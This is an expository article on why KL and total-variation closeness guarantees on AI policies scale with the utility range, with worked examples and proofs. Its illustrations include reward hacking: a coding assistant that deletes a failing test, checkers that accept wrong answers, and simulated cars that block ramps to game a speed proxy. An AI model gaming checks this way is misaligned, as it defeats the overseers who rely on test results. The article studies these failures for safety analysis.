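# Why divergence-based bounds on utility loss scale with the range of outcomes

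## What a closeness guarantee compares and promises

A closeness guarantee is an argument that an automated system, usually an AI model, is safe because it behaves almost exactly like a system people already trust. Users of the new system therefore lose at most a stated amount of utility compared with users of the trusted one. Statisticians measure the difference between the systems with a divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The usual inequalities cap the loss at a function of the divergence multiplied by the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes. A single very bad outcome can widen that gap so much that the cap is too high to rule anything out.

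The title of Cohen, Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper, *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, summarizes the argument. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) give a more exact version in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They study language models whose training score comes from an automatic checker, such as a set of software tests, and they call a wrong answer that the checker accepts a hack. They show that closeness to a reference model limits how far the rate of hacking can move from the reference's own rate. Closeness therefore guarantees that hacks are rare only if the reference seldom hacks. An exact copy of a reckless reference would satisfy a closeness guarantee, because the guarantee only limits the difference between the two models.

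### Policies, outcomes and utility

A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt and then draws one. The reference policy is the trusted policy we compare against, often the same model before its last stage of training. Since chance affects what happens when a policy runs, each policy produces a distribution of outcomes. P is the distribution produced by the policy under examination, and Q is the distribution produced by the reference policy.

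Utility is a number u that gives how good an outcome really is. Averaging u over Q gives the expected utility of the reference, averaging it over P gives that of the policy, and the loss that the guarantee is supposed to limit is the first average minus the second:

loss = E_Q[u] − E_P[u]

The utility range, R, is the highest possible utility minus the lowest. R doesn't depend on how likely each outcome is, so a possible outcome counts in full even if neither policy has ever produced it.

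The guarantee needs P and Q to be distributions over outcomes, but developers can most easily measure how the two policies choose single actions. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows that these two comparisons can give very different results. In one of its simulations, a policy gives insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes. At a typical moment, the trained policy was only a little more likely than the reference to give slightly less insulin, but the shortfall added up, and typical glucose levels ended far outside the healthy range. With a penalty on the KL divergence (defined below) between the action choices, the best version scored −73.4 thousand on the true measure of success, no better than the reference's −72.6 thousand. The same kind of penalty, applied to the situations the policy met and the actions it took over the whole run, raised the score to −48.9 thousand.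 This problem affects agents that act over many steps, but not a chatbot that gives one reply and stops, because the reply is all there is to compare.

### Three measurements on one small example

Suppose a coding assistant is asked to make a failing test pass, and only three outcomes are possible: it repairs the program, makes no progress, or deletes the test.

| Outcome | Reference Q | Policy P | Density ratio P/Q |
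|---|---|---|---|
| Program repaired | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| No progress | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Test deleted | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 |

The density ratio of an outcome is its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. Here the policy deletes the test ten times as often as the reference does, so the density ratio of that outcome is 10.

Total variation distance, or TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event, where an event may be a single outcome or a group of them. For the event "test deleted", the difference is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. This is the largest difference, so TV is 0.09. Adding "program repaired" to the event leaves the difference unchanged, and adding "no progress" reduces it to zero. TV also equals half the sum of the absolute differences for the individual outcomes, ½ × (0 + 0.09 + 0.09) = 0.09. It ranges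 from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. A TV of 0.09 means that nine percentage points of probability have moved between outcomes.

TV does not depend on where those points went. If the policy had moved them from "no progress" to "program repaired", giving probabilities of 0.59, 0.40 and 0.01, TV would still be 0.09, although no outcome would be more than 1.18 times as likely as before.

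KL divergence does register the difference. KL(P‖Q) is the average, under P, of the natural logarithm of the density ratio, and its unit is the nat. For the assistant that deletes tests,

KL(P‖Q) = 0.50 × ln(1) + 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.49) + 0.10 × ln(10) = 0 − 0.081 + 0.230 = 0.149 nats.

Individual terms can be negative, as the middle one is, but the total cannot. For the harmless variant, which repairs more programs without deleting more tests, the sum is 0.016 nats. The two policies have equal TV, but one has nine times the KL divergence of the other.

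### Why the order of P and Q matters

KL divergence is not symmetric. Swapping the two distributions means averaging under Q, and the example then gives

KL(Q‖P) = 0.50 × ln(1) + 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.40) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.10) = 0 + 0.099 − 0.023 = 0.076 nats,

about half the earlier figure. The deleted test, which dominated the first sum, now has a weight of only 0.01, because the reference hardly ever gets there.

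If the reference never deletes a test (0.50, 0.50, 0) and the policy does so one time in ten, KL(policy‖reference) is infinite, while KL(reference‖policy) is only 0.11. If instead the reference deletes tests one time in ten and the policy never does, KL(policy‖reference) is 0.11. KL(policy‖reference) is therefore the better direction for safety, because it penalises a policy for doing what the reference almost never does and penalises it less for merely giving something up.

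Most language model training also uses this direction, which practitioners call the reverse KL. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that they estimate it by drawing text from the new model and looking up the probability that the reference gives to the same text. The opposite direction needs samples from the reference, which suits training on a fixed stock of old outputs. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) adopts it for that reason. A developer who reports "the KL" without its direction leaves out essential information.

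Cohen and colleagues prefer KL(policy‖reference) to TV on safety grounds, and they support this preference with a theorem. If a policy pursues its objective as hard as a limit on TV allows, the only actions it takes more often than the reference does are the ones that are best for the objective. This is true even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy, and it is a problem whenever the objective is flawed. If the KL divergence is finite, by contrast, anything impossible under the reference is also impossible under the policy.

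Few disasters are impossible, though, and the protection against improbable ones is weaker. KL takes the logarithm of the density ratio, so a ratio of ten counts as 2.3 and a ratio of a million as 13.8. It then multiplies that logarithm by the policy's probability of the outcome, so even a very large ratio adds little to the total if the outcome is rare under the policy too.

A guarantee that a policy stays close to the reference Q does not guarantee that it stays close to the people whose conduct the developer trusts. Q is often a model trained to imitate those people, and KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality (the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour). The policy can therefore have a small divergence from Q, and the people a small divergence from Q, while the policy's divergence from the people is large. Cohen and colleagues prove this in two lines, and the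 proof works with numbers like these. For example, if a careful person never takes some action, the imitation takes it once in a thousand times because it cannot quite exclude it, and the policy copies the imitation exactly, then the policy's divergence from the imitation is zero and the person's is about 0.001 nats, but the policy's divergence from the person is infinite.

### Why people want the guarantee

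Designers can rarely write down utility, so they train on a proxy reward, a score that stands in for utility but may differ from it. Reinforcement learning, which tries actions and reinforces those that score well, then raises the score in any available way, including ways nobody had in mind.

In a traffic simulation used by Laidlaw and colleagues, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true objective is short journeys for everyone, and the proxy is average speed. The proxy is sensible for ordinary human driving, where faster traffic goes with shorter journeys. But training without any restraint produced cars that blocked the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic fast while the cars on the ramps stood still. This policy scored −57.4 thousand on the true objective, against −2.3 thousand for a reference policy that imitated ordinary driving. Human drivers rarely block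 a ramp indefinitely, so the proxy failed in situations that the reference policy would rarely produce. Keeping the trained policy close to the reference is meant to prevent most such errors. With a KL penalty on its actions, the trained policy scored −1.3 thousand, better than the reference.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the idea to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Their proxy was a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between passages to score new ones. They subtracted β × ln(P/Q) from each score, where P/Q is the density ratio and β is a chosen weight. On average, this subtracts β × KL(P‖Q). They did this partly to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid.

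*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used the same penalty and reported the effect of loosening it. Human judges liked the summaries better at first. With further optimisation, their approval fell while the approval predicted by the reward model did not, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the penalty itself. The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a second reward model to represent true utility, and its score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Adding the penalty worked like stopping training early and did not produce a better policy at the same distance. This does not undermine a closeness guarantee, which concerns only the distance. But the penalty only limits the damage the proxy can do and does not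 correct the proxy, which is why Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) call it a last-resort hedge in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

They also point to large training runs from 2025 that succeeded with no KL penalty at all. But *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that when a trillion-parameter model was trained without the penalty, the variety of its output collapsed and the reward crashed. In that case, the penalty kept training stable. Its presence in a training recipe is therefore weak evidence that anyone chose its strength to cap harm.

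A closeness guarantee needs a KL budget, an upper limit on KL(P‖Q), but a penalty only discourages divergence. Wang and colleagues note that the two are equivalent for a suitable penalty weight β. Moya and colleagues work out what a given weight guarantees under idealised, noise-free training that starts at the reference. If the checker accepts a share a of the answers at the start of such training, the divergence can never exceed (1 − a)/β. With a = 0.4 and β = 0.1, that limit is 6 nats. Whether 6 nats is close depends on what the policy could do within that limit.

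### A catastrophe at one in a million

One small example can illustrate all the bounds. Ordinary outcomes have utilities between 0 (worthless) and 1 (perfect), and one other outcome, the catastrophe, has utility −999. The utility range is therefore R = 1 − (−999) = 1000, and the catastrophe accounts for nearly all of it.

The reference reaches the catastrophe once in a million times, so by most standards it is trustworthy. The catastrophe lowers its expected utility by 0.000001 × 999, or about 0.001, so if its ordinary outcomes average 0.7, its expected utility is 0.699. Testing would be unlikely to reveal the danger, because ten thousand independent trials would have a 99 per cent chance of producing no catastrophe.

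This is reassuring only because the probability of the catastrophe is so small. A policy that reached the catastrophe once in a thousand times would lose about 1 unit of expected utility to it, which is the difference between a perfect ordinary result and a worthless one. Now suppose that a developer trains a new policy on a proxy reward, compares its outcomes with the reference's, and finds that P is close to Q. How much expected utility can the new policy lose?

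## Deriving the total-variation bound and why the utility range stays in it

The new policy can lose at most the utility range multiplied by the total variation distance:

E_Q[u] − E_P[u] ≤ R × TV

In the catastrophe example R is 1000, so a TV of 0.01 caps the utility loss at 10 units, ten times the difference between a perfect ordinary result and a worthless one. The proof is short enough to check line by line, and some utilities reach the bound exactly, so a better proof could not give a smaller cap for every utility with this range.

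### The proof

Write m for the lowest possible utility and M for the highest, so that R = M − m. Both must be finite.

Start by rescaling utility so that it runs from 0 to 1. Let v = (u − m)/R. Subtracting m lowers both averages equally and leaves the gap between them alone, while dividing by R divides the gap by R. Therefore

E_Q[u] − E_P[u] = R × (E_Q[v] − E_P[v])

and it remains to show that the gap in v is at most TV.

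Next, write each average in terms of the probability that v exceeds a level t. For any quantity between 0 and 1,

E[v] = ∫₀¹ Pr(v > t) dt

To see why, take a single outcome with v = 0.8. It exceeds every level below 0.8 and no level above, so the levels it exceeds have a total length of 0.8, which is v itself. Averaging over outcomes gives the formula. Applying it to both distributions and subtracting gives

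E_Q[v] − E_P[v] = ∫₀¹ [Q(v > t) − P(v > t)] dt

For each fixed t, "v exceeds t" is an event, so the bracket is at most TV by the definition of TV. The integral runs over an interval of length 1, so it is also at most TV. Multiplying by R completes the proof. Swapping P and Q gives the same bound on how much the policy can gain.

The coding assistant example shows where the inequality can have slack. Suppose a repaired program is worth 1, no progress is worth 0 and a deleted test is worth −4, so R = 5. After rescaling, the three outcomes have v = 1, 0.8 and 0. For levels below 0.8, "v exceeds t" means the assistant did not delete the test, which has probability 0.99 under the reference and 0.90 under the policy. For levels from 0.8 to 1, it means the assistant repaired the program, which has probability 0.50 under both. The integral is 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.072, so the loss is 5 × 0.072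 = 0.36. The bound is 5 × 0.09 = 0.45. All of the slack comes from levels between 0.8 and 1, where the two probabilities are equal.

*On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) lists a description of TV that also lets us prove the bound with almost no algebra. If we draw one outcome from P and one from Q, and correlate the draws so that they agree as often as possible, TV is the probability that they disagree. With a TV of 0.01, we can therefore pair up runs of the two systems so that 99 pairs in 100 end identically. Those pairs contribute nothing to the loss, and each of the others contributes at most R, so the average loss is at most 0.01 × R. R has to appear in the bound because TV limits how many pairs disagree but not how badly the policy does in those pairs.

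### Three printed versions and a factor of two

The bound is published in three forms. All are correct, but a developer who combines the formula from one source with the definition of distance from another can be wrong by a factor of two.

| Form of the bound | Distance it needs | Cap for the coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| R × TV | Largest difference for any event, from 0 to 1 | 5 × 0.09 = 0.45 |
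| ½ × R × L1 | Sum of absolute differences, from 0 to 2 | ½ × 5 × 0.18 = 0.45 |
| 2 × max\|u\| × TV | Largest difference for any event, from 0 to 1 | 2 × 4 × 0.09 = 0.72 |

The L1 norm in the second row is exactly twice TV, but Gibbs and Su point out that some authors call the doubled quantity "total variation distance". *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) does so, and its formula therefore contains half the range. (Distributionally robust optimisation studies decisions that hold up under the worst distribution within some distance of an estimate.) *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) uses the version with a maximum of 1.

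One of the two possible mistakes gives a loose bound, and the other gives a false one. Putting the L1 norm of 0.18 into R × TV gives a cap of 0.90, which is true but twice as high as it needs to be. Putting the TV of 0.09 into ½ × R × L1 gives 0.225, which is false because the assistant loses 0.36. The convention can be identified from the distance between two distributions with no outcome in common. If that distance is 2, the formula needs half the range.

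The form with max|u|, the largest absolute value that utility can take, comes from a slightly looser proof. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trains language models to write code over several attempts, multiplies the largest absolute value of the function by the L1 norm. For rewards between 0 and 1 this gives 2 × TV, whereas R × TV gives plain TV. The paper does the same for the total reward over an episode, so its final limit on the loss from the training shortcut is twice as large as its assumptions require. This doesn't affect its conclusion, which concerns only how the limit grows with the number of attempts and the permitted divergence. But a safety claim that used the constant from this proof would give a limit twice as large as necessary.

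The bound 2 × max|u| × TV also depends on where zero is on the utility scale. If every outcome has a utility between 1000 and 1001, a TV of 0.01 can lower expected utility by at most 0.01, but this bound gives 20.02. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change how much worse one policy is than another, so it shouldn't change the bound.

Kim and Sreenath (2026) avoid the extra factor of two at first in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, a paper on training simulated robots to cope with unfamiliar physics. They subtract the midpoint between the highest and lowest values before taking absolute values. The largest absolute value is then R/2, the L1 norm is 2 × TV, and the twos cancel. But the factor returns a few lines later, when they convert a limit ε on KL divergence into a limit on TV. Pinsker's inequality gives √(ε/2), but they use the larger and simpler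 √(2ε), which doubles the result. The final theorem can therefore be loose even though the lemma is correct, so constants like these need checking through to the last line of a proof.

### Multiplying utility by 1000

None of these forms removes the range (max|u| is only a clumsier substitute for it), and no other form could. Suppose a cap on lost utility depends only on P and Q, say 3 units whenever the KL divergence is 0.1 nats. If the policy does worse than the reference under some utility, even by 0.01 units, multiplying that utility by 1000 raises the loss to 10 units. This changes neither P and Q nor any divergence between them, so the cap of 3 is false. A large enough multiplier would exceed any other finite cap too, so a cap that depends only on the divergence and holds for every utility must be infinite whenever P and Q differ.

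The utility range is also needed to make the units match. Converting a loss from pounds to pence multiplies it by a hundred but leaves the divergence unchanged, because a divergence is a pure number. The right-hand side of the inequality therefore needs a factor in the same units as the loss, which the range provides.

*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* proves a general version for divergences that satisfy mild convexity and continuity conditions. It considers the largest rise in expected cost when the distribution can move up to a fixed divergence from a reference. Multiplying every cost by a constant multiplies this rise by the same constant, adding a constant to every cost leaves it unchanged, and it is zero only if the cost never varies. Any valid bound must therefore include some measure of how much utility varies. For TV that measure is the range, and for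 other divergences it is a different one, such as the standard deviation of utility under the reference.

Normalising utility is a common way to hide R, but the range stays in the bound as the unit of measurement. Chen and colleagues and Kim and Sreenath both assume that each reward lies between 0 and 1, so R = 1 for a single reward and can be left out of the formula. That is reasonable when the reward is the share of software tests a program passes, but it can mislead when catastrophes are possible. If we rescale the catastrophe example in this way, the catastrophe has utility 0 and all ordinary outcomes fall between 0.999 and 1. A TV of 0.01 then caps the loss at 0.01, which is still ten times the difference between a perfect ordinary result and a worthless one.

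### Relabelling the outcomes

Perhaps a cleverer divergence could help by penalising movement towards terrible outcomes more than movement towards harmless ones. The standard divergences cannot do this. TV, KL and the chi-squared divergence (the variance, under the reference, of the density ratio) all belong to the family of f-divergences, which Gibbs and Su define by a single formula:

D(P, Q) = sum over outcomes of Q(outcome) × f(P(outcome)/Q(outcome))

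Here f is a convex function, one whose graph never bends downwards. Setting f(x) to x ln x gives KL, |x − 1|/2 gives TV, and (x − 1)² gives chi-squared. The formula uses only probabilities, so relabelling the outcomes in the same way for both distributions reorders the terms of the sum without changing the total.

Suppose that the reference in the catastrophe example also answers entirely in rhyme once in a million times, and that a rhyming answer is worth 0.7, the same as an average ordinary one. One new policy rhymes once in a hundred times, taking the extra probability proportionally from all other outcomes. A second policy makes the same change to the probability of the catastrophe instead. Both have a TV of about 0.01 and a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats from the reference, and every other f-divergence from the reference is also the same for both. The rhyming policy loses essentially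 no utility while the other loses about 10 units, but a developer who knew only these divergences could not tell which of the two they were deploying.

A large distance can be equally uninformative. An assistant that changed only its greeting, in every reply, would have a TV of 1 from the original and would be just as useful. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note a related difficulty in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*. They apply the R × TV bound to models that answer questions about images, to limit how far a model's average score can shift when prompts are worded differently from those in training. If the training prompts form a finite list and the prompts in use vary continuously, TV can be 1 however similar the wording is. The bound is then vacuous because it equals R, the largest possible loss.

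Some distances take account of what the outcomes are. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. It requires a choice of how far apart the outcomes are, and if those distances reflect utility, it depends on the size of the catastrophe. Gibbs and Su repeat an example that compares a distribution that always gives 0 with one that gives the number n with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. The TV distance is 1/n, so it shrinks towards zero as n grows, while the Wasserstein distance stays at 1. If n is an amount of harm, the expected harm also stays at 1, since n × 1/n = 1. Two policies can therefore become arbitrarily close in TV without any reduction in the expected loss, provided that the worst outcome gets worse at the same rate.

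### A utility that uses up the whole bound

The scaling argument leaves open whether the constant in front of R × TV could be smaller, say one half. It could not. Take any P and Q, and let A be the set of outcomes that are likelier under the reference than under the policy. A is an event on which the two distributions differ by exactly TV. Now give every outcome in A the highest utility and every other outcome the lowest. The loss is

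(M − m) × (Q(A) − P(A)) = R × TV

with nothing to spare. *On the Random Sampling of Pairs, with Pedestrian examples* (2012) states the same fact as a property of TV itself: it equals the largest possible gap in expectation over all functions with values between 0 and 1.

A safety requirement usually amounts to a utility with only two values. "The assistant must not delete the test", for example, divides outcomes only into acceptable and unacceptable. A user of the coding assistant who cares about nothing else loses exactly 0.09 × R. The hacking rate that Moya and colleagues study also has two values per answer, since an answer either is a hack or is not. The catastrophe example is very nearly two-valued, because all the variation among ordinary outcomes amounts to a thousandth of the range. The slack in the bound therefore tends to vanish in the cases where people want a guarantee.

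Tang and colleagues give a similar example for prompts. Their hypothetical model earns the highest reward on every prompt format in the training pool and the lowest on one format outside it. When a share η of users switch to the outside format, the average reward falls by exactly η × R. This drop can't be predicted from the model's behaviour on the training pool.

### The exact worst case for a known utility

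In the two-valued example, we chose the utility to suit P and Q. Usually, however, a developer has a fixed utility and reference, and knows only that the policy's TV from the reference is at most some number δ. The worst policy that meets this bound can be described exactly.

A TV of at most δ means that we can turn Q into P by taking at most δ of probability away from some outcomes and adding it to others. Each piece of probability that moves costs the utility of the place it leaves minus the utility of the place it reaches. The costliest arrangement takes the probability from the best outcomes and puts all of it on the worst one:

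worst loss = δ × (average utility of the reference's best δ share of outcomes − lowest possible utility)

The best δ share consists of the highest-utility outcomes, taken in descending order until their probabilities under the reference add up to δ, with the last outcome split if necessary.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* proves an equivalent formula. Its authors work with losses, but in terms of utility their result is that the lowest expected utility within the TV limit is

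δ × (lowest possible utility) + (1 − δ) × (average utility of the reference's worst 1 − δ share)

The reference's expected utility is δ times the average utility of its best δ share, plus the same second term. Subtracting the worst-case expected utility from this cancels the second term and leaves the formula for the worst loss. The proof constructs a distribution with this loss, then uses a dual optimisation problem to show that no other distribution within the limit has a larger one.

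This cannot exceed R × δ, because the average utility of the best share cannot exceed the highest utility. It equals R × δ whenever the reference produces the best outcome with probability at least δ. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* derives that case separately, for a small enough limit and a finite list of outcomes that all have positive probability. The formula also explains the coding assistant's slack. With δ = 0.09, the worst policy would move nine percentage points of probability away from "program repaired" and lose 0.45. The actual policy moved them away from "no progress", which is worth one unit less, and lost 0.36.

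In the catastrophe example with δ = 0.01, ordinary outcomes average 0.7, so the best hundredth average between 0.7 and 1. The worst loss is therefore between 0.01 × 999.7 = 9.997 and 0.01 × 1000 = 10. Knowing everything about the reference's good behaviour would lower the cap of 10 by at most 0.03 per cent. The worst policy reaches the catastrophe about 1 per cent of the time, ten thousand times as often as the reference, and its expected utility is about −9.3 instead of 0.699.

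The reference's probability of catastrophe affects this calculation only slightly, through the averages. The lowest possible utility counts in full whether that probability is one in a million, one in a billion, or zero, because a limit on TV does not stop a policy from doing something the reference never does. The only way to avoid this is to require separately that the policy do only what the reference sometimes does. As *Distributionally Robust Optimization* notes, the worst outcome that the reference reaches with positive probability then replaces the worst possible outcome in the formula. A finite KL divergence from the reference guarantees that condition.

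The effect of the condition depends on whether the reference's probability of catastrophe is exactly zero. The figures below assume that the reference gives a perfect result at least 1% of the time.

| Possible outcomes | Reference's probability of catastrophe | May the policy do things the reference never does? | Worst loss at δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outcomes only | – | Yes | 0.01 |
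| Ordinary outcomes and the catastrophe | 0.000001 | Yes | 10 |
| Ordinary outcomes and the catastrophe | 0.000001 | No | 10 |
| Ordinary outcomes and the catastrophe | 0 | Yes | 10 |
| Ordinary outcomes and the catastrophe | 0 | No | 0.01 |

With the extra condition in place, the cap rises from 0.01 to 10 when the reference's probability of catastrophe goes from zero to one in a million. Ten thousand trials would probably look the same in both cases, so testing cannot establish that the lower cap applies. That requires an argument that the outcome is impossible for the reference, for example because the system has no access to the machinery involved. An argument from the model's own behaviour is unlikely to be enough, since a language model normally assigns positive probability to every string of text.

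The exact formula can give different limits for gains and losses, whereas R × TV gives the same limit for both. A policy within the same TV limit can gain at most δ × (highest possible utility − average utility of the reference's worst δ share). In the example, the catastrophe makes up only a ten-thousandth of the reference's worst hundredth, so that share averages no lower than about −0.1 and the largest possible gain is about 0.011, compared with 10 from R × TV. A developer who allows a TV of 0.01 in the hope of a better product can therefore gain at most about a hundredth of a unit, but has ruled out only losses greater than 10.

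## Turning a KL budget into a cap on lost utility, for one choice and for a whole episode

The cap R × TV needs a total variation distance, but developers usually limit or report a KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality converts one into the other:

TV ≤ √(KL/2), and therefore loss ≤ R × √(KL/2)

A KL budget of 0.02 nats, for example, limits TV to 0.1 and the loss to a tenth of the utility range. TV is the same in both directions, so the formula works with either KL(P‖Q) or KL(Q‖P), and the smaller one gives the lower cap. For the coding assistant, with R = 5, the two directions give caps of 1.37 and 0.98. Its actual TV gave a cap of 0.45, and its actual loss was 0.36. Converting from KL makes the cap looser, so a developer who can calculate TV directly should do that instead.

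### Pinsker's inequality and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality

Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, gives a proof of Pinsker's inequality that starts with two outcomes. Suppose one outcome has probability p under the policy P and q under the reference Q, so TV is |p − q|. When q equals p, the KL divergence is zero. As q moves away from p, the divergence grows at the rate |q − p|/(q(1 − q)). Since q(1 − q) is never more than ¼, the rate is at least 4 × |q − p|, and integrating it from p to q gives KL ≥ 2(p − q)², which is Pinsker's inequality rearranged. If there are more outcomes, we can take the event on which P and Q differ most and record only whether it happened. This leaves TV unchanged and cannot raise the KL divergence, so the inequality still holds.

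The formula fails for large divergences. TV never exceeds 1, but √(KL/2) reaches 1 at 2 nats, and from there on the bound is vacuous. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality does not have this problem:

TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

Its right-hand side stays below 1 for every finite divergence. One proof starts by adding up the smaller of the two probabilities for every outcome, which gives 1 − TV, and then the larger, which gives 1 + TV. The product of the two sums is 1 − TV², which is at least e^(−KL) by the Cauchy–Schwarz and Jensen inequalities.

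Both inequalities always hold, so a developer can use whichever gives the lower cap. Pinsker's gives the lower cap up to a KL divergence of about 1.6 nats, and Bretagnolle–Huber does above that (*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, 2024). Koolen (2020), in *On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound*, derives a formula for the smallest cap on TV that holds for every pair of distributions with a given KL divergence. The formula has to be evaluated numerically, and the fourth column of the table gives the results.

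| KL divergence (nats) | Pinsker, R = 1 | Bretagnolle–Huber, R = 1 | Smallest valid cap, R = 1 | Lower of the two inequalities, R = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.10 | 0.071 | 71 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 224 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 707 |
| 2 | 1.0 (vacuous) | 0.93 | 0.87 | 930 |
| 10 | 2.2 (vacuous) | 0.99998 | 0.99995 | 999.98 |

A tighter conversion would therefore lower the cap only a little. The cap is high at 10 nats because a policy with that budget can be very different from the reference. For example, a policy that always does something the reference does once in 22,000 times has a KL divergence of ln(22,000), or about 10 nats. The last column uses the range from the catastrophe example, where the cap is 71 units even at 0.01 nats.

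### The budget shrinks with the square of the range

Developers often start from the other end, with a loss τ that they are willing to accept. Setting R × √(KL/2) to be at most τ and solving for the divergence gives

KL ≤ 2 × (τ/R)²

Because of the square, a range ten times larger makes the budget a hundred times smaller for the same cap on loss. For a cap of 0.1, the budget is 0.02 nats when R = 1, 0.0002 nats when R = 10 and 0.00000002 nats when R = 1000.

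The last of these budgets would rule out almost any useful training. It keeps TV at or below τ/R = 0.0001, which limits how much the probability of any event can change, good or bad. A model that solves 40 per cent of its tasks could improve to at most 40.01 per cent.

Canonne shows that the constant in Pinsker's inequality is the best possible for small divergences, so a guarantee that uses only R and the KL divergence can't allow noticeably more divergence. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the exact KL inequality for two outcomes is much tighter than Pinsker's for rare events, so a guarantee can allow more if it also uses the reference's probability of the catastrophe.

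### Adding up the divergence over a whole reply

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training software usually compares the two models token by token. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual estimate as the log-probability of each token under the new model minus its log-probability under the reference. The caps above require the divergence between whole replies, which is the sum of these differences over a reply, averaged over replies the new model writes.

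The sum is correct because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it (the context). The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and taking the average gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL for the whole reply = sum over positions of the average KL between the two next-token distributions

For KL(P‖Q), the average at each position is over the contexts the policy reaches. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove the rule in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* for the opposite direction, KL(Q‖P), where the average is over the contexts the reference reaches.

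Suppose the divergence is 0.0001 nats at every token and the reply has 4,096 tokens. The total is 0.41 nats, and Pinsker's inequality caps TV at 0.45. A developer who put the per-token figure into the formula would get 0.007, which is too small by a factor of 64, the square root of 4,096. If the software reports an average over all tokens in a batch, multiplying it by the average length of a reply gives the total.

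It also matters whether the KL divergences are added before or after converting to TV. The TV over a whole episode is at most the sum of the per-token TVs, but converting each token's 0.0001 nats to a TV bound of 0.007 and then adding gives 29, which is vacuous. Adding the KL divergences first and converting once gives 0.45. Adding TVs can still be better when a developer has measured them directly and found them far below the Pinsker value. Li, Liu and colleagues note that this happens when the two models differ on only a few tokens.

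The chain rule also covers an agent that acts, observes the result and acts again. The environment is the same under both policies, so the probabilities of its responses to a given history cancel in the density ratio, and only the action choices contribute to the sum. This is how the insulin policy in Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation could end up so far from its reference.

### Small changes with large consequences

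An environment cannot increase the TV or KL divergence between two policies, provided that it responds to both in the same way. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. It holds even when a small difference in actions can have a large effect, such as when a coding agent deletes a company's customer database because it typed one wrong character in a file path.

Consider the KL divergence between the two policies' joint distributions over replies and outcomes. By the chain rule, it equals the divergence between replies, because the outcome has the same distribution under both policies once the reply is fixed. It also equals the divergence between outcomes plus a remainder that cannot be negative. The divergence between outcomes is therefore at most the divergence between replies.

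If the TV between the two policies' commands is 0.01, the TV between their outcomes is at most 0.01, even when those outcomes include the loss of the database and the company closing. The severity of these outcomes affects the bound only through R. A developer can therefore measure closeness on the text a model writes, without simulating what might follow, but can't learn R from that text.

The condition about the environment can fail in practice. If users trust the new model more and approve its commands without reading them, the same command leads to different outcomes for the two systems. Comparing the text the two systems produce would not reveal that difference.

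### Longer episodes can widen the range

A single score at the end of an episode, such as whether the program works, keeps the same range however long the episode lasts. If an agent instead collects a reward between 0 and 1 at every step and utility is the total, then R = T after T steps. A discount factor γ multiplies the reward by γ for each step of delay, so the total is at most 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ). Kim and Sreenath use this setting. A discount factor of 0.99 gives R = 100, and 0.999 gives R = 1000.

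When rewards add up, a longer episode raises the cap twice, once through R and once through the accumulated divergence:

loss ≤ T × √(T × KL per step/2)

With 4,096 steps and 0.0001 nats per step, the cap is about 1,850 out of a possible 4,096. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the cap by 2.8. We can tighten it a little by capping the loss at each step separately and summing the caps, which gives about 1,240. This total is lower because each step's reward depends only on the actions up to that point, so less divergence has accumulated to affect the early rewards.

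Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, separate the two effects for systems that learn by imitating an expert. An older bound multiplies the range of the total reward by the number of steps and by the average error rate per step. When the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, this bound grows with the square of the episode's length. Foster and colleagues instead multiply the range by the probability that the imitator's choices differ from the expert's at least once in the episode, with no further factor for length. For an expert that never acts at random, they also bound the loss by four times the range times the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between distributions over whole episodes. Training on log-probabilities can keep this distance small however long the episodes are.

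Their experiments are consistent with this. With total reward scaled to the same range at every length, imitators of a simulated walking robot did no worse in longer episodes, and imitators in an Atari game did slightly better. The results for language models were less clear. The probability of any disagreement is a poor measure for language models, because two identical models that choose words at random will usually write different replies. The TV between two identical models is zero, so R × TV correctly gives a bound of zero.

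### Trust-region bounds limit a different error

Some bounds in research on training language models limit the error of an approximation used in training. That error can be far larger than the difference in utility between the two policies, which is why these bounds look much worse than the cap of 0.45.

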